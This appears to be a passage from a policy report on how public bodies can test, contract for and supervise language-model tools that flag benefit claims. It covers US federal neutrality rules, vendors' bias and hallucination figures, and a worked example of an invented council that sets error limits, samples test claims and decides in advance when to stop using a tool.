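Rotterdam's model learned to score welfare recipients from the city's past investigations. A company can now build a similar tool without past cases by giving written instructions to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Developers of these models publish scores for political neutrality, and the US government has made neutrality a condition of its contracts since December 2025. A buyer could read the scores and contract terms and still not know how often the finished tool would wrongly flag an honest claimant.

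### How a language model becomes a classifier

Suppose an integrator wants to sell a tool that checks housing benefit claims. It writes instructions for a language model to compare each claim with the payslips and bank statements, answer "refer" or "pay", and explain why. For each claim, the integrator's software sends the model these instructions and the claimant's documents. The model returns a few sentences, and the software shows the caseworker the answer and the reasons. Some products also ask the model for a score and refer every claim that scores above a threshold.

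A model's instructions can act as a threshold even when the model produces no score. Suppose a model told to refer claims with "any inconsistency" catches 95% of frauds and wrongly refers 12% of honest claims. Told to refer only "clear contradictions", the same model catches 70% of frauds and wrongly refers 2% of honest claims. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent, the first wording would produce 1,366 referrals with a precision of 14%, and the second would produce 336 with a precision of 42%. The model's developer could not have given the buyer either figure, because both depend on a phrase that the integrator wrote.

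The model's output also depends on the documents it receives. A model that reads typed payslips well may misread a photograph of a handwritten one. The integrator also decides how much of a long file to send to the model.

A model's name may not identify the version in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the company's coding tool, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. An error rate is measured for one combination of model version, instructions, documents and threshold, and changing any of them can make the measurement useless.

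Language models are also less consistent than conventional classifiers. Developers usually build some randomness into how a language model selects words, so the same claim can get different answers. If a model refers a borderline claim 70% of the time, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. Integrators can reduce this randomness but often cannot remove it.

The written reasons improve on Rotterdam's bare score. If the tool flags that the March payslip shows more income than the claimant declared, a caseworker can check this in seconds. But reasons help much less with omission errors. If the model misses a forged payslip, it still produces a fluent explanation of why the claim looks sound.

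The developer of a conventional classifier needs past cases with known outcomes to train it, and can set some aside to measure errors. An integrator that only writes instructions for a language model needs no such cases. Its tool doesn't learn directly from officials' old suspicions, as Rotterdam's did, but the integrator can also start selling it without measuring its error rate.

### What M-26-04 requires

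In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget followed it in December with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

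Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training and known risks;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Cards often include benchmark scores, but the memo does not require them. Bias test results appear only in a second list, of information an agency may request if it thinks it needs more. That list also covers the instructions, filters and further training that an integrator adds to another company's model. Neither list includes an error rate on the agency's own task. A benefits office could collect all four required items without learning how many honest claimants the tool would flag.

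The older memo M-25-21 partly fills this gap, because its testing requirement for high-impact systems would cover many tools that help decide benefits. M-26-04 adds no testing requirement. It also exempts national security systems and free open-source models, and it expires in December 2027 unless the OMB extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter issued to contracting officers in May, is considerably stricter than the memo. Staff must assess a system's likely impact before inviting bids. Solicitations should describe the intended use and set minimum accuracy thresholds. The system must also be tested for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before the department relies on it, although the letter does not specify who runs the tests.

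The contract clause attached to the letter is weaker. Contractors promise "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, but a product with good processes can still make many mistakes. Contractors also run the bias evaluations themselves, repeat their checks every year and provide summaries if the department asks. The clause contains no maximum error rate, so a contracting officer has to put one elsewhere in the contract. If the officer does, the department can demand corrections at the contractor's expense, withhold payment and, in the end, terminate the contract.

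Under the same clause, contractors accept that outputs are "advisory only" and may not present them as replacing human judgement in decisions with legal or other significant effects. This rules out one kind of objectivity claim, and it relies on the human reviewer, whose limits Green documented, to catch the tool's errors. For now, the letter does not cover the large contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories.

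### Whether the memo helps buyers

M-26-04 gives agencies some of the bargaining power that city officials told researchers they lacked. A contracting officer whose vendor calls basic documents "proprietary" can now point to a government-wide rule. The memo tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) warns that contractors could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. That risk gives vendors a reason to be careful about what they promise.

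The memo is also flexible. It covers models inside other companies' software, and it states that truth-seeking will matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Its requirements are modest too, since Crowell & Moring point out that it bans no particular model and that many developers already publish at least some of the required information. The drawback is that a vendor may be able to comply largely by sending documents from its website.

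Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the memo a good starting point but objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for model cards, and the card for Grok 4.1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, did not contain the word "bias". Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts. xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September 2025, charged each agency 42 cents.

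Hickok also complains that reports of bad outputs go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. The complaint is only partly fair, because the memo also tells agencies to create a reporting process for their own staff. But the memo provides no such process for claimants who suspect that a language model misread their file.

More than 20 procurement professionals whom Hickok interviewed agreed that AI needs robust evaluation, and they wanted it to be independent of the vendor, which would remove the vendor's conflict of interest. But if the evaluators tested only the underlying model, agencies would still not know the error rate of the product they had bought.

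Another risk is that vendors will use the memo to make a new claim of objectivity. A vendor that has won a federal contract can tell its next customer that its product meets the government's "Unbiased AI Principles". This sounds like a test result, but the agency may only have collected four documents.

### How developers measure neutrality

The bias tests that M-26-04 makes optional already exist. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicised its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI had published a test of its own models a month earlier.

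OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It penalises five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Strongly charged liberal questions produced the most bias.

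OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because most people ask about topics other than politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, public policy or social issues come up in about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low but 17 times the advertised figure.

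Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model gave both sides equally helpful and detailed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

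There are some reasons to take Anthropic's results seriously, even though it used Claude to grade Claude. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but avoided the request.

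Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the largely automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced 99% for three Claude 5.5 models in October. The site could not find how many pairs Anthropic had used or what had graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own through two of the models, and its graders passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 82% to 100%.

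OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers readers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no newer score.

Outsiders have reached conflicting conclusions about the same companies' models. Schaul (2026) put researchers' questions about American political disputes to several models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The model behind ChatGPT answered almost every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT wrote mostly neutral texts about Swedish politics. That study covered about 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Grok was the outlier, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

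The two results are compatible because the Post counted whose arguments appeared in answers about American disputes, whereas the Swedish researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on a Swedish proposal. They may also have tested different versions of the models. A vendor citing the Swedish result as evidence of neutrality and a rival citing the Post against it could both be truthful.

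### What an even-handedness score means for a claimant

A test for political bias is useful to an agency buying a chatbot that will answer citizens' questions about policy, but it is a poor guide to a tool that decides who gets benefits. Such a tool may have to judge whether a payslip is genuine, which is not a political question. The test compares how a model treats two sides, so it cannot detect errors that are equally common on both. A model that recommended refusing every claim would pass, because it would treat liberals and conservatives identically.

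Hiring is closer to politics, because a CV may mention work for a party or campaign group. A politically even-handed model might be less likely to mark such candidates down, but nobody can infer that from how it writes essays about healthcare. A model that ignores politics could still reject qualified candidates, or reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

Some developers' tests resemble these decisions more closely. One Anthropic system card includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions about short passages. A bad result would be a useful warning to a welfare office, but the office could not infer a false positive rate from a good one, because the passages are much simpler than a claimant's file.

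A developer's score may not apply to the product on sale. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions that the company uses in its own app, and found that such instructions can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. Integrators don't have to use those instructions. According to a footnote, customers who build on Claude can configure it to reflect "their own values and perspectives", within the company's usage policy. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models, but many models could give more neutral answers when prompted to. Other instructions could presumably make a model less neutral.

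### Claims about invented facts

Vendors of language models also make claims about hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Outsiders have checked some of these claims.

After several lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases, legal publishers began selling research tools that retrieve real documents before the model writes an answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford, tested such tools with just over 200 legal questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool did so in about a third. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated in 43%, so retrieving documents did help.

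The LexisNexis claim may have been literally true. The company promised that linked citations would lead to real documents, but the researchers also counted as errors answers that described the law wrongly or cited a real case for something it did not support. A lawyer could follow every link to a real judgment and still give a client bad advice.

The study is a limited guide to current products. The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and some of their questions deliberately contained false premises, so the error rate in ordinary use may have been lower. The researchers also had difficulty getting access. Thomson Reuters let them test its Westlaw tool only after an earlier version of the study, which had tested another of its products, drew criticism.

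Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patients' data. Pieces denied breaking the law and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. If Pieces advertises such a figure again, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor to check it.

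A hospital could hardly have verified the original claim. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Finding none in 3,000 summaries would only support a rate below 1 in 1,000. The company could also decide which errors counted as "severe". A hospital would have learned more from a rate covering all errors, even if it was less impressive, with a definition of error it could apply to its own patients.

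### How often models guess

When a claimant's file lacks a payslip, a good tool should report that it cannot decide. Some models guess instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Suppose an agency can choose between two models to process 500 benefit claims that lack enough evidence for a decision. One model guesses on 60% of them, so it decides 300 claims and returns 200 to staff. The other guesses on 5%, so it decides 25 and returns 475.

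An agency could not get such numbers from Artificial Analysis's test, which measures models' factual knowledge. A model that guesses about obscure facts may still avoid guessing when a file is incomplete, and an integrator can also instruct it to return unclear claims to staff. The guessing rate also leaves out the questions that the model got right, so it doesn't measure the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high guessing rate and still make few mistakes overall.

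A model that rarely guesses also leaves more work for staff. In the example, an agency that chose the more cautious model would have to find staff for 475 unclear claims, and an agency with a large backlog might prefer a tool that guesses.

An agency may not know which model its tool uses, since "built on Gemini" could refer to any of several Google models. An integrator might also switch models to save money without changing its product's name. The Department of Energy's clause requires advance written notice of material changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. M-26-04 only advises agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures.

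## How a buyer can test and supervise a decision tool

Eastmoor is an invented council that receives 10,000 housing benefit claims a year, about 200 of them fraudulent. A vendor offers the council a language-model tool of the kind described earlier, which marks each claim "refer" or "pay" and gives reasons. In its brochure, the vendor calls the tool "objective, unbiased and 95% accurate". Eastmoor can check all of this before anyone's benefit depends on the tool, though the checks take months and some are hard to do well.

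### Turning the brochure into limits

Eastmoor's staff begin by replacing each claim with a statement that a test could show to be false.

| Brochure | Eastmoor's requirement |
|---|---|
| "Objective" | At least 98% of claims get the same answer when the tool reads them twice |
| "Unbiased" | The tool refers no more than 2% of honest claims in any of four groups (men and women, with and without English as a first language) |
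| "95% accurate" | The tool refers at least 70% of fraudulent claims and no more than 2% of honest ones |

A tool that only just met these limits would refer 336 claims a year, 140 fraudulent and 196 honest. Eastmoor's investigators can handle about 350, and its councillors are willing to defend 196 needless investigations to catch 140 frauds, though another council might not be. The College of Policing's guidance, *Validation and verification*, advises British police forces to set such limits by weighing the harm each kind of error would do. Missing someone at risk of death, for example, is far worse than delivering burglary leaflets to one postcode too many. The College also tells forces not to use accuracy as a measure for classifiers.

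The College treats generative AI separately and suggests measures such as relevance and fluency. Eastmoor's tool uses a generative model, but it sorts claims into two categories, so a fluency score would not measure its false positives.

For false referrals, a limit on each group's error rate works better than a limit on the gap between groups. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the UK public sector, Boban (2025) advises teams to write down the maximum acceptable error rate at the planning stage. One of its examples of a passed fairness test is "no significant disparity >3%". If that means three percentage points, it is too loose for false referrals. A tool that referred 0.5% of honest English speakers and 3.5% of other honest claimants would pass, even though it wrongly referred the second group seven times as often.

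Eastmoor also needs to know how well its caseworkers perform now. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to document the existing process precisely before the AI is introduced. If caseworkers currently refer 3% of honest claims for investigation and catch half the frauds, a tool that just meets the limits would be an improvement. If they refer 1% and catch 70%, the same tool would double the number of honest people under investigation and catch no more fraud.

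### How many claims to test

The College requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. Eastmoor can start by testing the tool on closed claims from its files. Vendors may cooperate even before a sale. Aival, which sells software for testing other firms' AI, reports that vendors are willing to provide results on a customer's data if asked. Aival has an interest in saying so, but Eastmoor loses nothing by asking.

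If the tool makes no errors on a sample of *n* honest claims, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 honest claims, that limit is about 1%, which at Eastmoor would mean 98 false referrals a year.

Measuring an error rate takes more claims. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, Eastmoor needs roughly this many honest claims:

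*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of error of one percentage point, the required sample is about 1,825. Eastmoor needs a sample of that size for each group it reports separately, or 7,300 for all four.

Checking whether a tool meets a limit can take fewer claims. Eastmoor could test 1,000 honest claims from each group and pass the tool only if it refers 12 or fewer in every group. A tool with a true rate of 2% or more in some group would then have less than a 5% chance of passing. But a good tool would often fail too. With a true rate of 1% in every group, it would have a 79% chance of passing in each and a 39% chance of passing in all four. Testing 2,000 honest claims per group, with a limit of 29 false referrals in each, would raise its chance of passing in all four above 90%.

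Small groups are the main difficulty. If a tenth of claimants belong to a group, Eastmoor receives about 980 honest claims from it each year, so it needs just over two years of files to reach 2,000. Eastmoor also cannot report on groups it does not record, and many councils record claimants' ages but not their ethnicity.

Frauds are even scarcer. If Eastmoor found 200 frauds to test the tool on and it missed 60, the true share missed could be from 24% to 37%, so the council could not be sure the tool had met its 70% target.

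### Finding the true answers

To test the tool, Eastmoor draws claims at random and asks experienced staff to judge each one from the full file, without seeing the tool's answer. Two people judge each claim separately, and a third settles disagreements. Staff may also answer "cannot tell", and Eastmoor reports those claims separately instead of counting them as successes. The council does not treat the results of past investigations as the true answers because, as in Rotterdam, people were investigated partly on suspicion.

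When fraud is rare, even the few mistakes that careful staff make can ruin a test. Suppose staff correctly identify all 200 frauds among 10,000 claims but also label 1% of the honest claims, or 98, as fraudulent. A flawless tool would then seem to miss 98 of 298 frauds, or 33%, and Eastmoor would reject it.

If two people each spend 20 minutes on every claim, labelling 10,000 claims would take them more than 6,600 hours in total. Eastmoor can avoid most of this work by running the tool on all 10,000 claims first. Staff then label every claim the tool referred and an equal number drawn at random from the rest, mixed together so that they cannot tell which ones the tool referred. For a tool that just met the limits, they would label 672 claims in about 450 hours.

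Because almost all claims are honest, the number of false referrals gives a good estimate of the false positive rate, both overall and for each group. The method is much worse at finding missed fraud. The 9,664 claims that the tool did not refer would include 60 frauds, and a random sample of 336 of those claims would contain about two.

A language model may also give different answers to the same input. The College suggests running a generative tool several times on the same text to see how consistent it is. Eastmoor runs every test claim twice, which also checks whether the tool meets Eastmoor's requirement for "objective".

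The College recommends following the test on old claims with a trial in live conditions with a few users. The outputs must not affect the public during this trial, and developers must lock the tool so that it cannot change during a round of testing. Eastmoor runs the tool on three months of new claims and hides the tool's answers from the caseworkers who decide those claims. A council that skips this trial could miss the kind of problem that Amsterdam discovered only in its pilot.

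There is some evidence that local tests work. The Michigan hospital and the city of Amsterdam both found serious errors that earlier figures had not shown. But both had unusually skilled staff, so an ordinary council might not do as well.

### Testing the reviewers

The vendor points out that a caseworker will check every referral. Given the research on reviewers, Eastmoor has good reason to measure how many errors the caseworkers catch. It takes 40 referrals that the local test showed to be false, changes the names, and mixes them into the caseworkers' normal queue over two months, making sure that no letter goes out. It also adds 40 correct referrals, because a caseworker who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

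Suppose the caseworkers catch 12 of the 40 false referrals, a rate of 30% with a 95% interval from 18% to 45%. If the tool errs on 5% of 10,000 claims, as the brochure implies, it makes 500 errors. If the caseworkers catch other errors at the same rate, about 350 remain after review, with a range of about 275 to 410 based on the interval. Caseworkers who see only referrals cannot catch missed frauds, but these made up only 10 of the 500 errors in the earlier example of a 95% accurate tool.

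The result also suggests that review could not make up for a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, the tool would wrongly refer 490 honest claims. Caseworkers would have to catch 60% of those to bring the number down to the 196 that Eastmoor is willing to accept, and 60% is well above the top of the interval.

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Measuring a 30% catch rate to within five points would take about 323, nearly a third of everything in the reviewers' queue. Eastmoor plants 40 twice a year and combines the results if neither the tool nor the training has changed much.

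The override rate, the share of the tool's decisions that staff overrule, is easier to measure. Boban includes it in the UK framework and warns that a high rate may point to a lack of trust or a poorly performing model. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because staff rarely overrule either an excellent tool or a bad one that they don't check. Planted errors avoid this problem because Eastmoor knows which answers are wrong.

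Planted errors take up staff time, and some caseworkers will see them as a trap. Eastmoor should tell staff that the tests happen and report results only for the team as a whole, because people who fear for their jobs may start rejecting good referrals to be safe. Staff who know about the tests may also be more alert than usual, so the true catch rate could be lower than the measured one.

If the catch rate is poor, reminding staff to think critically about the tool's outputs may not help. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, suggests that buyers could require prompts that do this. A similar reminder made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight simulator, but benefits staff may react differently from students. Eastmoor can test the prompts by planting another 40 errors after adding them, but with so few cases, a rise in the catch rate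 from 30% to 40% could easily be chance.

### Writing the contract

Model contracts have wording for most of what Eastmoor needs, but the council has to set the error limits itself. The Australian template's suggested terms for a cloud service are 99.5% availability and a response to major outages within an hour. The template has no suggested maximum error rate, so the buyer has to put one in the specification. A buyer who leaves the specification vague would get precise promises about outages but only general promises that the tool will not discriminate or cause harm.

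| Term | Eastmoor's contract | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Error limits | No more than 2% of honest claims referred in any group, and at least 70% of frauds | Left to the buyer |
| Testing | Eastmoor may run any claims it likes through the tool | Buyer may test, with an optional right to leave after a trial |
| Changes | Notice of any change to the model, instructions or threshold | 90 days' notice, including for retraining and tuning |
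| Retesting | No change goes live until it passes the original test | Changes face the same acceptance tests as the original product |
| Logs | Documents read, answer, reasons and model version for every claim | Automatic records of decisions and outputs, open to the buyer during the contract |
| Stopping | Eastmoor can switch the tool off itself | A "circuit breaker" that the buyer can operate |
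| Leaving | No exit fee after a failed test, and no automatic renewal | Optional clause for a fixed term without automatic renewal |

False alarms count directly toward the error limits, whereas New York's formula for ShotSpotter rewarded them. Eastmoor can also list the limits among the contract's "service levels". Under the template, a seller that misses a service level must cut its price as agreed and, if the buyer asks, produce a plan to fix the problem within five days.

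The template includes an optional trial clause. Acceptance tests under a related Australian agreement last 45 days by default, and two people working full-time would need about that long just to label Eastmoor's 672 claims. If the council uses the clause, it should negotiate a longer trial or label some claims before the trial starts.

The contract must also settle who is responsible for the tool's instructions. In the template's version for off-the-shelf products, the buyer is responsible for refining the system and monitoring those refinements. The seller's fairness duties do not apply to the extent that the buyer caused the problem. If an Eastmoor manager rewrote the instructions to catch more fraud, the vendor could blame the council for a rise in false referrals. The law firm Gowling WLG argues in *Procuring trust* that duties should follow control, so a supplier that controls a model's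 design and updates should have the matching duties. Eastmoor could leave the instructions to the vendor, or edit them and pay for a new test each time.

Test claims contain bank statements and other private documents. The template requires the seller to keep a buyer's inputs confidential and not to incorporate them into an AI system unless the contract says otherwise. The second requirement also helps keep the test valid, because a tool trained on Eastmoor's test claims might do well on them without doing any better on new ones.

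Well-written contract clauses do not guarantee good supervision. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary on the EU's 2025 clauses gives little help with putting them into practice. The Australian template is more practical, but it is not evidence that buyers who use it end up with better tools.

### Retesting when the model changes

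An error rate applies only to the version Eastmoor tested. Under the template, the seller can use only an underlying model that the buyer has specified or approved, but a later change to that model needs approval only if the change breaks the buyer's requirements. Eastmoor should therefore write the exact model version into its specification.

The 90 days' notice may be hard to get, because an integrator can warn Eastmoor of a new model version only if the model's developer has warned the integrator. The template's notice rule also covers error corrections, so, read literally, it would make Eastmoor wait three months for an urgent fix. The council could let urgent fixes go live immediately and retest the tool within two weeks.

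Retesting takes much less work than the first test. Eastmoor runs the new version on the same 10,000 claims and checks only those the two versions classify differently. Suppose the old version just met the limits. The new one refers 90 claims that the old one did not, 80 of them honest, and no longer refers 60 that the old one did, 45 of them honest. False referrals rise by 35, from 196 to 231, and the false positive rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, which exceeds the limit. Overall accuracy falls only from 97.4% to 97.0%, so a vendor that reported accuracy alone could call the update harmless.

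Eastmoor should keep its test claims away from the vendor and replace some of them every year. Otherwise the vendor could keep adjusting the instructions until the tool passed the test on those particular claims.

If the new version fails, Eastmoor will want the old one back. Sanchez-Graells describes another set of model clauses, the SCL AI clauses, which oblige the supplier to return to an earlier, sound version if the AI malfunctions. With a language model, the supplier can do this only while the developer still offers the old version. Before it signs, the council should ask how long the developer will keep old versions available.

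A tool's performance can also change without any change to its software. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a model's accuracy drifts as its data change or as adversaries adapt. In Eastmoor's case, fraudsters may learn which kinds of forged payslip get through. The council therefore tests the tool on recent claims at least once a year, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

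### Deciding in advance when to stop

A council that depends on a tool could find reasons to excuse a bad result, as British police chiefs did with face search. Before seeing any results, Eastmoor should decide which ones would lead it to stop using the tool.

Under the first such rule, the council does not deploy the tool if it wrongly refers more than 29 of 2,000 honest claims in any group during the test on past claims. Once the tool is live, Eastmoor counts each month how many referred claimants turn out to be honest.

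The tool handles about 817 honest claims a month, so at a false positive rate of 1% it would make about eight false referrals. Eastmoor suspends the tool if it makes 17 or more in a month. A tool that stayed at 1% would reach that number by chance in about one year out of twenty. If the rate rose to 3%, Eastmoor would have about a 95% chance of catching it in the first month. If it rose to 2%, the chance would be 47% in any one month and about 85% within three months.

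These counts come from investigators, who may take months to clear someone and may fail to clear some people they should because they trust the tool too much. Staff who have not seen the tool's answer should therefore re-examine a few referrals each month.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the tool. The College wants an ethics body to scrutinise the results, and the chief constable to sign off any decision to deploy. In the UK framework, testing of a major system ends with one of three recommendations: proceed, proceed with conditions, or not ready. "Proceed with conditions" is an easy recommendation to make when a project is late, so Eastmoor attaches a date to each condition and suspends the tool if the vendor misses the date. The council also publishes its stopping rules, so claimants and councillors will see if it changes them.

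Finally, the council needs a way to handle claims without the tool. Boban warns that automation can erode the skills staff need to catch an AI's errors or take over when it fails. Each year, Eastmoor has caseworkers decide a few hundred randomly chosen claims without the tool. This gives up a little of the time the tool was meant to save, but it keeps staff in practice and lets the council keep comparing the tool with its own caseworkers.

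### What a small buyer can do

A council with 500 claims a year could not follow this plan. It would need almost four years to collect 1,825 honest claims, even without dividing them into groups.

A small council could share the test with others. Ten small councils that use the same model version, instructions and threshold can pool their claims and split 450 hours of labelling into 45 hours each. A pooled result can hide a failure at one council, as it can in New York's hiring audits, so each council also checks 50 of its own honest claims and investigates further if the tool refers three or more. This check has an 89% chance of prompting an investigation if the local false positive rate is 10%, and about an 8% chance of prompting a needless one if the rate is 2%.

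Small councils can also borrow much of the paperwork. In *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025) advise US local governments to join networks such as the GovAI Coalition, which publishes templates for AI policies and risk reviews. They also recommend contract terms that make vendors disclose new AI features and let the buyer decline them. One city in their research added a checkbox to its purchasing software for purchases involving AI, and the software sent the requests staff had ticked to a trained reviewer.

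A small council has too few reviewers to examine every system. Eslami and colleagues describe a GovAI Coalition method that sorts systems by how badly they could harm someone and whether that person can opt out. Under this method, a grammar checker doesn't need a full review, but Eastmoor's tool does, however little it costs, because a false accusation can seriously harm claimants and they can't opt out.

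British police forces can send their test plans to a College of Policing panel of research specialists. A similar national service for councils would spare each of them from hiring a statistician. Involving purchasing and technical teams early also helps. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency finds that agencies often bring these teams in too late, which causes delays.

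Buyers who want a complete procedure can use the engineering association IEEE's standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025. Its abstract lists steps from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Waters and Miller described the draft standard in *Raising the Global Standard* and named "the pressures of AI infallibility" among the problems buyers face. The standard runs to 177 pages and sells for $179 (IEEE, 2025). The price is small compared with the cost of 450 hours of labelling, but a small council still needs someone with time to read the standard and put it into practice.

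A council that cannot manage even a shared test can use the tool for a safer task. For example, it could use the tool to list missing documents but not to refer anyone for investigation. If the tool wrongly reports that a payslip is missing, a caseworker can see the mistake by opening the file.
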